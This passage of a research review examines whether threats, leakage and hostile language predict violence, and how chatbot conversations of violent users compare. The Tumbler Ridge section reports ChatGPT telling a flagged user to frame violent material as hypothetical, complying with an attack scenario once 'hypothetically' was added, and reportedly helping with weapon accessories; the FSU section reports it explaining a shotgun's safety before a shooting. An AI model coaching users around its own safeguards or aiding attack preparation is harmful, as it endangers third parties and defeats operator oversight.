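Threats look much more serious in research on people who threaten someone they know. In *Threats to Kill* (2008), Lisa Warren, Paul Mullen and colleagues followed 613 people whom courts in Victoria, Australia, had convicted of threatening to kill. Within ten years, 44% had another conviction for violence, and 19 people, or 3%, had committed homicide. Another 16 had killed themselves. The rate of later violence was 58% among those with a history of psychiatric treatment.

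At a homicide rate of about two per 100,000 people a year, roughly one person in 5,000 would kill someone over a decade. Among Warren's offenders, one in 32 did. But much of that difference must come from the kind of people who are convicted of making threats. Courts convict only some of those who shout "I'll kill you" in an argument, and the people convicted are more likely than average to be young men with earlier convictions, or to drink heavily. Warren and colleagues had no comparison group of similar offenders who had made no threat, so their study shows that the group was dangerous but not how much of that danger the threat itself indicates.

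*Assessing Risk Factors for Intimate Partner Homicide* (2003), by Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues, compared women whose partners had killed or tried to kill them with other women whose partners had abused them. Women whose partners had threatened to murder them were 15 times more likely than other women to be killed. Friends or relatives answered on behalf of the women who died, and they may have remembered threats better because of what followed. Other things that often accompany such threats, such as earlier beatings and a gun in the house, probably also explain some of the effect. Even so, it is hard to see how correcting for these problems could lower the ratio from 15 to below 1, as it was for the letters to Congress.

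Calhoun and Weston, who developed the pathway to violence for threat managers, call this difference the intimacy effect: the closer the speaker is to the target, the more seriously an assessor should take a threat. It probably has several causes. A stranger who threatens a senator would have to find the senator, travel and get past the guards, while a husband who threatens his wife may already be in the same room. Famous people also get threats from huge numbers of strangers who will never act on them, so false alarms are very common. In an abusive relationship, the threat often follows earlier violence. The abuser also loses little by warning his victim, because she already fears him and may have nowhere to go.

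Conflict between people who know each other is also a risk factor outside the home. *A Multifactorial Model of Threat Assessment Activity Applied to Educational Settings* (Viñas-Racionero, 2018) examined 332 cases reported to the police at an American university. Unresolved personal conflicts were among the factors that raised the risk that someone would physically approach the target.

However, attackers who know their targets don't always warn them. CNA (2026), an American research organisation, found that current or former students had carried out 28 of 35 active-shooter attacks in schools, yet the Safe School Initiative found that few attackers had warned their targets. The intimacy effect should be strongest where violence arises from a continuing quarrel or repeated abuse. A person planning an ambush has a reason to keep quiet, even if they know the target.

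A reader of the parking message should therefore consider who the threat is about. If the writer had added, "I told her I'd kill her if she ever left," he would be reporting a threat to a former partner, which would be far more worrying than a boast that he had written the same thing to a senator.

### What followed threats in Florida schools

School records come closest to showing what happens after a large number of ordinary threats. Florida requires its schools to assess threats, and *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) analysed 14,126 cases from 1,692 schools. It reports that 1,533 cases (10.9%) resulted in an attack and 38 (0.4%) involved a serious injury.

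Those two percentages, 10.9% and 0.4%, can't be shares of the same total. The 1,533 attacks are 10.9% of all 14,126 cases, but the 38 serious injuries are only 0.27% of the cases and 2.5% of the attacks. Slides by one of the researchers, *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment* (Cornell, 2025), show 38 serious injuries among 9,876 cases, which is 0.4%. The injury figure therefore seems to leave out several thousand cases, most likely because the schools had not recorded whether anyone was hurt.

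Kerere's count of 1,533 attacks probably also includes attempts that somebody stopped. *School Threat Assessment in Florida*, an earlier report by the same research group (Maeng, Cornell and colleagues, 2023), had information on attempts for 14,365 cases from the 2021–22 school year. Students carried out the threat in 843 cases (5.9%) and were stopped while trying to in another 916 (6.4%). Unless the two samples differ greatly, 1,533 is too large to include only completed attacks. *BTAM*, a review by Daviess (2026) of what follows school threat assessments, describes a five-state study in which 57 of 234 cases of attempted violence were stopped. The 10.9% is therefore probably the share of threats that students tried to carry out, and the share they completed may be about half of that.

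Most of these incidents were also much less serious than a shooting. Maeng and colleagues counted any physical assault as carrying out a threat. They write that the largest group typically involved one student threatening to hit or fight another. They defined a serious injury as a broken bone or an injury that required a hospital stay.

#### Transient and substantive threats

Florida's schools use guidelines that Cornell helped to develop at the University of Virginia, and he has a financial interest in training people to use them. Under the guidelines, a team decides whether a threat is transient or substantive. A transient threat is an expression of humour, rhetoric, anger or frustration that the student can clear up with an explanation or an apology, leaving no intent to harm anyone. If the team can't resolve a threat that way, it is substantive and the school must take precautions. A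 substantive threat to hit or fight someone is classed as serious, and one to kill, rape or badly injure someone with a weapon is classed as very serious.

Cornell illustrates this with a boy named Ben, whom two students report for saying he will kill a classmate, Caleb. In one version, Ben was angry because Caleb had taunted him about a basketball game, but he has no interest in killing anyone and is sorry he said it, so the threat is transient. In another, Ben says he won't kill anyone but expects a fight if the taunting continues, which makes the threat substantive. In a further version, Ben denies saying anything, but a police officer reports that the two boys belong to rival gangs and that Ben is rumoured to have a gun. This version is plainly the most worrying, even though it is the one where Ben doesn't sound angry.

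Under these guidelines, anger can be a reason to take a threat less seriously, because it is an innocent explanation for violent words if the student calms down and the other evidence fits. The team tests this explanation by talking to witnesses and the intended victim, and by asking the student things like what he meant and what he is going to do now. An AI system could ask a user those two questions, but it would have only the user's word for the answers.

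The Florida records show how well the teams' judgements worked:

| School's classification | Cases | No attempt | Attempted but stopped | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious substantive | 695 | 66.0% | 21.4% | 12.5% |
| Serious substantive | 2,026 | 65.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Transient | 8,667 | 91.7% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Not a threat | 2,957 | 96.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |

The teams had classified as substantive 938 of the 1,750 threats that students tried to carry out (a sensitivity of 54%) and 1,783 of the 12,595 that they did not (a false-positive rate of 14%). The likelihood ratio for a substantive classification is therefore about 3.8, which is useful but modest for a judgement that trained adults make after interviewing people who know the student. About two-thirds of the students with substantive threats never tried to carry them out.

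The true ratio may be higher, because schools supervise students more closely after classifying a threat as substantive, and some of those students must have given up their plans as a result. Maeng and colleagues also suspect that some schools recorded a fight that had happened before the assessment as a threat carried out, then classified the threat as transient because the quarrel was over. One district accounted for 44% of the transient threats that students carried out.

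Teams assessed only students who had made a threat or alarmed someone. The records therefore show how much a team learns by investigating a threat, but not how much a threat by itself raises the probability of an attack.

### Leakage

Two-thirds of the people in the Exceptional Case Study Project had revealed something about their plans without threatening the target. Threat assessors call this leakage. In *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (2011), Meloy and the former FBI profiler Mary Ellen O'Toole define it as communicating to a third party an intent to harm a target. If Ben tells a friend that he is going to kill Caleb, that is leakage, whereas saying it to Caleb would be a direct threat.

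The third party is usually a person, such as a friend, classmate or sibling, but people also leak in diaries, letters, videos and public posts. Leakage can be deliberate or accidental. Meloy and O'Toole list motives that include excitement, anxiety about the coming act, and a wish to get attention or frighten people. O'Toole's earlier FBI report, *The School Shooter* (2000), adds that leakage can be a cry for help. These motives would produce very different messages. Someone seeking attention may exaggerate, while someone afraid of what they are about to do may sound miserable and speak in hints.

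O'Toole's report also classes trying to get an unwitting friend to help prepare for an attack as leakage. One example is a student who asks a friend to buy ammunition, supposedly for a hunting trip. Such a request would contain no anger or violent words, and the friend would have no obvious reason to worry.

Leakage is common among attackers, as the FBI's study of active shooters also suggests, since 56% of them leaked their intent. We are much less certain how common it is among harmless people. In Clemmow and colleagues' study, 12.8% of ordinary respondents had expressed a desire to hurt others. Comparing the two figures gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. That is only a rough guess, because a desire to hurt people is a looser standard than an intent to attack a target, and a leak that includes a name and a date must be far rarer among harmless people than an angry remark.

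Leakage is probably less useful to an assessor among people who have already caused alarm. Neither leakage nor direct threats clearly separated the nine German school shooters from the 31 students of concern. This is probably a selection effect, as with anger, because many students become a concern through something they said.

### Is a chatbot more like the target or the confidant?

Attackers rarely warn their targets but often tell someone else what they plan to do. Operators of an AI system might therefore see quite a lot of plans in advance if attackers treat the system like a friend, but should expect to see very few if attackers treat it like a target. No study has tested which is the case, so the answer here is an inference from research on human audiences.

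In most conversations, the chatbot seems closer to the confidant. A user who discloses a wish to hurt someone usually means a third person, who can't read the chat, so the disclosure doesn't warn the victim. A chatbot is also available at three in the morning, when a frightened or desperate person may have no one else to talk to. People also use chatbots for practical help, which makes them a natural place for the leakage O'Toole describes, in which someone gets an unwitting helper to assist with the preparations. Someone could now ask an AI system the question about ammunition that a student once asked a friend, using the same pretext.

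Other motives for leakage apply less well to chatbots. A boy who wants his classmates to admire or fear him gains nothing by boasting to a chatbot. Users who know that the operator may read their messages and call the police also have a reason to be careful. People may therefore send chatbots cries for help and requests for assistance, but boast to friends and on social media.

Telling an AI system about a planned attack may be even more like writing in a diary than like telling a friend. Fein and Vossekuil counted journals and diaries along with conversations, and a diary can contain a complete plan that nobody else learns about until investigators open it. A chat log would be similar if nobody reviewed it, except that the AI system replies to the user.

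When the user's quarrel is with the AI company itself, the nearest precedent becomes the letters to public figures. Someone who tells a chatbot that they will shoot its developers is in effect addressing the target, because the message reaches the large and well-known organisation that runs the chatbot. The letters suggest that a company watching only for people who send threats would miss many of those likely to turn up at its offices.

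Researchers could test much of this with chat logs from known attackers. They would need a complete set of recent attackers who had regularly used a chatbot, including those whose chats never made the news. They could then compare what each attacker told the chatbot with what that person told friends, wrote privately and said to the target. A large share of the logs, perhaps half or more, should contain some sign of the plan if attackers treat the chatbot like a confidant, but hardly any should if they treat it like a target.

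That would still give only the sensitivity. To find the false-positive rate, an operator would have to draw a random sample of users, count how many had made similar statements, and let independent researchers check court records for what those users later did. This would raise considerable privacy problems. An easier but weaker test would be to survey people who admit to having threatened someone, as Almond and colleagues did, and ask whom they told beforehand, with AI systems among the possible answers.

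## Whether hostile language separates attackers from people who only talk

Someone reviewing chat logs usually has only the text, while a threat-assessment team can interview the person who made a threat. Software can score text for anger, hatred and threat, and researchers have tested whether these scores differ between people who became violent and people who wrote similar things but hurt nobody.

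### How software scores a text

The simplest tool is a word list. The one psychologists use most is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which reports the share of a text's words that fall into each of 117 categories, according to *Text Psychometrics*. Its anger category includes "hate" and "kill". The anger score doesn't depend on who is speaking or why, so "I'd kill for a coffee" raises it just as a threat would.

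A trained classifier instead learns from texts with labels such as "threat" and "no threat" which words, punctuation and other features go with each label. A language-model rater often needs no such training. Someone describes in a prompt what to look for, and the model returns a rating, sometimes with reasons.

Researchers can check any of these tools against human readers' labels or against what the writers later did. A tool can match the labels closely and still predict the writers' actions badly, because human readers also misjudge who is dangerous.

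### The Grievance Dictionary

A group at University College London built *The Grievance Dictionary* (van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues, 2020), a word list for threat assessment, because LIWC was not designed for that purpose. They asked 21 professionals, with an average of 16 years' experience in threat assessment, how they would judge from a text whether its writer would act on a threat. The researchers cut the resulting 79 factors to 22 categories that a word list could plausibly capture, including hate, frustration, weaponry and planning. They left out mentions of a target because the relevant words would differ in every case.

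Thirteen PhD students then suggested words for each category, and software added synonyms and related words. 2,318 people rated how well each word fitted its category from 0 to 10. The recommended version keeps the 3,643 words with an average rating of at least 7. A text's score for hate is the share of its words that are on the hate list.

Words in the same category have a fairly weak tendency to appear in the same texts. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this tendency, averaged only 0.26 in the 2021 journal version of *The Grievance Dictionary*, with 0.16 for grievance and 0.12 for fixation. Psychologists usually want at least 0.70 from a questionnaire, but word lists score lower because writers rarely repeat an idea in several different words. LIWC, for example, averages 0.34. *Translating the Grievance Dictionary* (2025) found the Dutch and German versions about as reliable as the English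 one, and the Italian version less so.

To test the dictionary, the researchers cut 22 manifestos by lone-actor terrorists into 4,572 pieces of about 100 words. They compared these with ordinary blog and forum posts, and with posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They also had pairs of texts by the same person, one abusing a politician and the other an essay about whatever came to mind. The table gives the average percentage of words that matched each category.

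| Category | Terrorist manifestos | Stormfront posts | Ordinary posts | Abuse of politicians | Free-form essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 4.17 | 1.22 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Violence | 3.74 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| Weaponry | 3.00 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Hate | 2.04 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| Grievance | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 1.71 |
| Frustration | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 1.91 |

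The terrorists used more than twice as many hate words as the Stormfront users, but the two groups differed more in their use of words about soldiers, violence and weapons. They differed least in their use of words for grievance and frustration. The free-form essays, which were not meant to be hostile, contained more hate words than the abuse and over three times as many frustration words. People who confide in a chatbot may well write more like the essayists than like the terrorists, and some of them would get high scores.

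Short messages make this worse. The parking message from the start of this reference has 29 words, including "hate", so its hate score is at least 3.4%, well above the average for terrorist manifestos. The letter message scores almost the same. The worrying part of the parking message, the request to find out where the ex-partner parks, adds nothing to its score.

A classifier that used all 22 scores told manifesto pieces from ordinary posts with 96% accuracy and from Stormfront posts with 94% accuracy. These figures are weak evidence that the scores can predict violence. A manifesto about an attack and a blog post about a hobby differ in topic, as van der Vegt and colleagues point out, so the classifier may only have learned to recognise the topic. With just 22 authors, pieces of the same manifesto were probably also in both the training and test data, which would have let the classifier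 recognise individual writers.

The 2020 version shows how much the base rate matters. The classifier caught 94% of the manifesto pieces and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary posts, a likelihood ratio of about 31. Yet only 17% of the texts it flagged came from manifestos, which is what one would expect if the test had the full collection's ratio of 149 ordinary posts to each manifesto piece. In the published version that figure is 97%, mainly because the test set had equal numbers of each. Far fewer than one in 150 chatbot users are future attackers.

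The 2020 version also includes a test that the published one leaves out. The researchers trained a classifier on manifestos and ordinary blog posts, then tested whether it could tell Stormfront posts from ordinary forum posts. Its accuracy was between 51% and 55%, barely above chance. Van der Vegt and colleagues concluded that the dictionary was not yet suitable for predicting real-life outcomes. They wanted a comparison between violent texts by people who went on to attack and equally violent texts by people who did not.

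### Violent and non-violent extremists

The criminologist Ryan Scrivens and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They showed a former violent extremist a list of about 7,000 people who had posted in Stormfront's Canadian section. The former extremist picked out 49 users known to have attacked people, and 50 who had gone to rallies or handed out flyers but had no known history of violence.

Scrivens then coded 3,000 posts by these two groups and other users of the forum for *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (2022), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. The non-violent users' posts contained more of almost every kind of alarming content. They had 1,328 instances of extremist ideology and 87 personal grievances, compared with 748 and 48 in the violent users' posts. Non-violent users advocated or encouraged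 violence 28 times, and violent users 10 times. The main exception was the use of terrorist symbols and movement slogans, which appeared 61 times among the violent users and 21 times among the non-violent ones.

None of these codes measures anger directly. The closest one covers violent, ideologically motivated outbursts, which Scrivens found four times among the non-violent users and three times among the violent ones. Those numbers are too small to show a difference.

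Scrivens and Chermak (2025), in *Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists*, suggest that violent extremists keep a low profile because they fear the police and anti-fascist groups. They advise analysts to worry less about frequent posters and more about people who post rarely. That advice could mislead, because the 49 violent users averaged about 257 posts, fewer than the non-violent users' 353 but far more than the forum section's average of about 18. Someone looking for people who hardly post would have missed most of them. The informant may have recognised only the regulars, in which case the sample is weak evidence about the quietest users.

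The difference also depends on which days researchers examine. Half the posts in another sample came from the forum's busiest days. On those days, violent users urged or prepared for action 147 times and non-violent users 92 times. On other days, the figures were 79 and 140, so the totals for the two groups were almost equal.

The Stormfront studies do measure violence, but they rely on one person's knowledge of who had committed it. They also don't record when the violence happened, so some posts may have come after it. The safest reading is that, among committed extremists on a public forum, more extreme talk does not signal more violence.

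In *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization*, Brown, Smith and colleagues (2024) used court convictions instead of an informant. They compared 26 right-wing extremists who were later convicted with 48 who held similar views but had no such conviction, using 119,473 posts from Gab, Discord and the neo-Nazi forum Iron March. One researcher coded the posts of ten people from each group without knowing who had been convicted.

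| Content | Share of posts, convicted | Share of posts, not convicted | Likelihood ratio per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 3.71% | 2.38% | 1.6 |
| Threat of violence | 0.30% | 0.11% | 2.7 |
| Offline action | 0.81% | 0.28% | 2.9 |
| Weapons | 0.77% | 0.06% | 13 |
| Inciting violence | 0.28% | 0.32% | 0.9 |

The groups differ noticeably on weapons, but with only ten people in each, one or two gun enthusiasts could account for much of the difference. The outcome also includes more than violence. Only about ten of the 26 had been convicted of murder or assault. Seven had been convicted of possessing weapons or terrorist material and three of making threats, so in some cases the talk may have been close to being the crime itself.

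Brown and colleagues then trained classifiers on all 74 people's posts, always testing them on people left out of the training data. Given ten posts by someone who was later convicted and ten by someone who wasn't, the best model would rank the convicted person's batch as more suspicious about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Talk of violent action raised a batch's score, while hate speech lowered it, the reverse of what the hand coding had found. Together, the two results suggest that hate speech had a likelihood ratio not far from 1 in this group.

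Without punctuation and post length, the same model reached only 58%. Convicted users wrote longer posts with more punctuation, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of emotional intensity. However, convicted users wrote 91% of the posts from Iron March, a forum, and only 10% of those from Discord, a chat platform. People write longer posts on forums than in chat rooms, so the model may partly have been detecting which site a post came from.

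### Threats that writers carried out

Extremist forums contain mostly ideology, but linguists have also compared actual threats whose outcomes they know. In *Pledging to Harm*, Hurt (2020) analysed 14 written threats, six by people who then attempted violence and eight by people who did not. The threats from people who did not attempt violence contained significantly more violent language and sounded more menacing, while those from people who did dwelt more on right and wrong. Hurt suggests that people who had decided to act were explaining themselves, while the others wanted their words to have an effect. In *Perseus's Shield*, Hurt (2025) again reports more hostility from writers who did not go on to violence.

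Fourteen texts is a very small sample, and the way they were selected could easily produce this result, as it could for the letters to Congress. A threat that is never carried out usually becomes public only if it frightens someone enough to call the police, while even a mild threat becomes public if its writer attacks someone.

Hurt's thesis also describes a 2006 study by Sharon Smith, which found that threateners were more likely to approach, stalk or harm someone if their messages were polite or tried to persuade. Whether the threat was direct, conditional or implied made no difference. The politeness result resembles the one for letters to Congress and has the same weakness, because approaching someone is not the same as attacking them. Gales (2017), in *Threatening Stances*, argues that fear of arrest may affect how people write threats, which makes the threats they carry out harder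 to tell apart from those they don't. Gales also found that common beliefs about how threats sound often conflict with how people write them.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a larger study, *Threatening Letters*, which analysed 450 letters. Writers were more likely to be arrested for violent behaviour if their letters expressed hate, and also if their language was incoherent, which the study used as a measure of mental confusion. Police may look harder at people who write hateful letters, which would inflate the effect of hate. The two results may also be compatible. If the arrests were mostly for fights and other impulsive violence, hate in a letter could be a sign of a violent temper but not of a planned attack.

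### Language models as raters

Language models can take account of context that word lists ignore, and they are good at recognising threats. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) reports that three small open models, once fine-tuned, outperformed word counts and older classifiers. Two of them, Mistral and Llama-2, did best even when life-threatening texts were very rare in the data. The test measured whether the models could reproduce the texts' labels, so it does not show which writers would act.

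*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (2026) had GPT-4 and Claude rate the severity of risk in short case descriptions. On cases of partner violence, GPT-4 matched the participants' own ratings 88% of the time and Claude 86%. Both models always identified these cases as partner violence. This study also compared ratings only with other ratings, and did not follow anyone to see whether violence occurred.

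Models can agree with experts much less on subtler judgements. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested models on a related task, rating replies to hateful posts. Two models agreed with each other on whether replies were coherent at a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but one of them agreed with the experts at only 0.21. An operator that uses a second model to check the first could therefore be reassured when both are making the same mistake. The models in the study are well behind today's best, though larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones.

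Human labels are not a reliable standard either. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) notes that people often disagree about what counts as violent content online, and that researchers often trust models' interpretations of it without enough scrutiny. Researchers do not yet seem to have used language models to code warning behaviours, such as fixation or last resort, and then checked who became violent. The German and North American studies of warning behaviours suggest that such a study would be more useful than another test of whether models can detect hostility.

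### Jokes, quotations and dialect

Many false alarms come from violent words that don't express the writer's own wishes. "He said he'd kill me if I left" is a report from a possible victim. A novelist may need a convincing threat, a fan may quote a violent lyric, and "my boss is going to murder me" usually means that the writer expects trouble at work. Most of the messages that matched Zeng and colleagues' profanity patterns weren't abuse, which gives some idea of how often a word list can be wrong.

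Suicide researchers have tried to solve the same problem. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, a word list flagged 8,247 pieces of text that teenagers had typed. The researchers then used GPT-4o mini to classify whether each was in the first person, current and authentic, giving it up to 100 other entries the teenager had typed within an hour before or after. An operator could screen threats in the same way, and the surrounding messages would often show that a threat was a lyric or a joke. This would remove many false alarms, but not the sincere threats that nobody carries out.

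Errors caused by dialect are different because they affect some groups of users much more than others. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that people who labelled tweets for several widely used datasets tended to rate African American English as more toxic. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

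Later work suggests that the problem is hard to remove. In 2021, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues found that existing methods for correcting biased toxicity classifiers had limited success, although relabelling the training data with dialect in mind helped. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly based on their dialect alone. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death.

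Toxicity labels and hypothetical verdicts don't measure violence, but a simple calculation shows how dialect bias could affect a warning system. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of users with harmful intent and 10% of harmless users, a likelihood ratio of 6. If it flags 20% of harmless speakers of one dialect, but still flags 60% of the speakers with harmful intent, the ratio for that group falls to 3. A reviewer who treats every flag as equally strong evidence would then overestimate the danger from flagged speakers of that dialect.

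## What people who used chatbots for harm wrote to them

The evidence above covers what people wrote or said to other people. Since 2025, courts, police and journalists have also made public some of what violent or threatening users typed to chatbots. We know of only a handful of cases, and most reveal only a few quoted lines from weeks or months of conversation.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said the account was flagged for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Lawyers for a 12-year-old girl allege that the system flagged "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Some of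 OpenAI's safety staff reportedly wanted to alert the police, but the company banned the account without telling anyone.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote that the company discovered her second account only after her name became public. Its system for catching banned users who return had not detected her.

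Most of what we know about the messages comes from Mark Follman, a journalist at the American magazine Mother Jones, who says he reviewed "significant portions" of both accounts' histories. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. Van Rootselaar wrote long fantasies about mass killings, discussed firearms and explosives, talked about becoming notorious, and uploaded graphic images of violence and self-harm. She told ChatGPT from her second account what had happened to the first. The chatbot explained why OpenAI had flagged the content and advised her to present such things as fictional or hypothetical. When it refused to write a scenario about an attack on a college campus, she added the word "hypothetically" and it complied. On the day of the attack, she asked when in the school day shootings happen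 and what time well-known past shootings had taken place.

A second article by Follman, in November, added details about weapons. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, reports the allegation that ChatGPT helped her assemble and use 3D-printed accessories. One was an ammunition device with the name "Jess" on it, and the chatbot reportedly called it "super cute".

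These accounts need some caution. Follman's first article did not disclose its sources, as The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out, and the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. But a federal judge in California has since described the logs in similar terms, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her ruling of 3 December came in lawsuits that victims, their families and the provincial government have brought against OpenAI. She wrote that the user had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. OpenAI had asked her to keep all the logs secret, but she ordered the release of most of them on 8 December, holding back conversations that involved "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons.

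None of the messages journalists have described is an outburst of anger at ChatGPT or at anyone Van Rootselaar knew. Her interest in weapons, fame and earlier killers stands out, and threat assessors would recognise it as a sign of preparation and of identification with past attackers. Her last questions, the closest to the attack, sounded the least violent. A reporter or a school security planner could have asked them in the same words.

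OpenAI also knew less about Van Rootselaar than other people did. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and had been hospitalised against her will. She had started a fire at home in 2023, and the police had once taken guns from the house. They later returned those guns, and she used different ones in the attack. Someone who knew all this would probably have found the June 2025 messages more alarming. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town because the company had not alerted the police.

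### Two users whom companies reported to the police

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT he was going to kill his former girlfriend. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news story that draws on American coverage, gives the fullest list of what he wrote. He said she would be dead by the end of the month, and that if he couldn't have her, nobody would. He recorded her hobbies and the places she often went. He planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports facility, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, and to have sent her photographs of guns.

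OpenAI detected the conversation, reviewed it and told the FBI, which passed the information to the police in Florida, who arrested him. He lost his job, pleaded guilty, and received eight years of probation with two years of electronic monitoring. His lawyer said he had never owned any guns.

The messages are obviously hostile, but OpenAI hardly needed the hostility to recognize the danger. Written in a businesslike tone, the same plan would still have included a victim, a place, a deadline and a weapon, along with the suicidal thinking that is common among people who kill. The photographs, if he really sent them, were the kind of threat to a former partner that domestic violence researchers take most seriously. He resembles the writer of the parking message at the beginning of this reference, but he already knew where to wait for his victim.

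We can't tell whether he would have done it. If his lawyer was right about the guns, he had lied to a chatbot about being armed, which suggests fantasy or boasting, but he could still have bought a gun later. His lawyer also had good reason to make him look harmless. The guilty plea doesn't settle the question, because someone can be guilty of making a threat without meaning to carry it out.

The second case is more recent, and the public knows less about it. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the chats, an employee read them, and the company decided that the threat was credible and informed the local police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a serious felony in Florida. Wilkins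 quotes only the words "shoot up" from the plan, so readers can't tell whether she was furious, joking or miserable, or whether she had mentioned a weapon or a date.

According to the sheriff, she admitted using Claude like a "diary", and she apparently didn't realise that anyone at Anthropic could read it. If that is accurate, she was neither warning the sheriff's office nor trying to frighten it. This is a single case, but it fits the idea that people treat a chatbot more like a confidant than a target. Using Claude as a diary also makes her words harder to interpret, because people write in diaries about things they would never do.

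### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. A 20-year-old man was charged with the shooting. His case is the best documented of the four because a Tallahassee television station, WCTV, obtained his ChatGPT conversations from a state's attorney's office. According to Mother Jones (2026), which describes WCTV's findings, he had written about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union would be busiest. Three minutes before the first shots, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun. ChatGPT explained how and offered to tailor its answer if he had a different model of shotgun.

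Futurism also reports that he asked how the country would react to a shooting and which ammunition to use. Another article in Mother Jones (2026) describes him as lonely and suicidal in the months before. His reported messages show despair, curiosity and much practical interest, but no rage.

OpenAI says it identified his account after learning of the shooting and then gave the information to the police. In a lawsuit over the shooting, the company has argued that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is reasonable for almost any one of his questions, since students ask when the union is busy to avoid the lunch queue, and gun owners ask about safety catches. It is much weaker when applied to his whole history, because few people who ask about the union's busiest hours have also asked about suicide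 and the sentences that school shooters get. The question about the shotgun would have come too late for a referral in any case.

Follman showed that a harmless person can write the same things. He asked ChatGPT how to keep a common rifle from jamming, and in a later test added that he planned to practise "shooting a lot of things in a short amount of time". The chatbot gave him detailed tips both times. A reviewer who read only the second message would have had good reason to worry, even though Follman meant no harm.

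### Comparing the four cases

The table lists what journalists, police and courts have reported, some of which remains an allegation.

| | Tumbler Ridge | Florida man | Florida woman | Florida State University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible anger | None reported | Yes, at his former girlfriend | Unknown | None reported |
| Target | A college campus, in one scenario | His former girlfriend | A sheriff's office | The student union |
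| Means | Guns and explosives | Guns he claimed to own | Shooting | A shotgun and ammunition |
| Timing | Time of day of school shootings | By the end of the month | None reported | The busiest hours |
| Suicidal signs | Images of self-harm | A plan to kill himself | None reported | Suicidal thoughts |
| Company's action beforehand | Ban, no referral | Referral to the FBI | Referral to local police | None known |
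| Outcome | Eight people killed | Probation | Felony charge | Two people killed, six injured |

These cases show that someone can use a chatbot throughout the preparation of a mass shooting without writing anything that a detector of angry language would flag. The two attackers' messages sound calm or unhappy, and the only user whose reported messages were plainly hostile toward a particular person hurt nobody. This doesn't mean that calm users are more dangerous. The police arrested the angry man before his deadline, so he may have been as dangerous as the attackers, and reporters searching thousands of messages for evidence about guns may not have quoted the ordinary complaints.

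Information about means appears in all four cases and is probably the least surprising entry in the table, because companies look for it and journalists write about it. Suicidal signs appear in three of the four cases, which is consistent with the FBI's finding that about half of active shooters had been suicidal at some time. A user who writes about wanting to die usually poses no danger to others, so suicidal signs alone can't serve as a warning. But a reviewer who looks only for aggression could miss them.

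### Other violent users

Two less well documented cases fit the same pattern. A 37-year-old military veteran who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and evading surveillance. OpenAI said that the chatbot had given him only public information, along with warnings. In Finland, a teenage boy used ChatGPT for nearly four months before he stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in May 2025. Finnish authorities said that he had made hundreds of queries, including some about stabbing tactics, hiding evidence and mass killings.

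Others treated a chatbot more like a friend. A Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty to stalking and violently threatening 11 women had called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend", and used it to justify his thinking, according to court documents. His case shows that hostility sometimes accompanies harm, though he presumably directed more of it at the women than at the chatbot.

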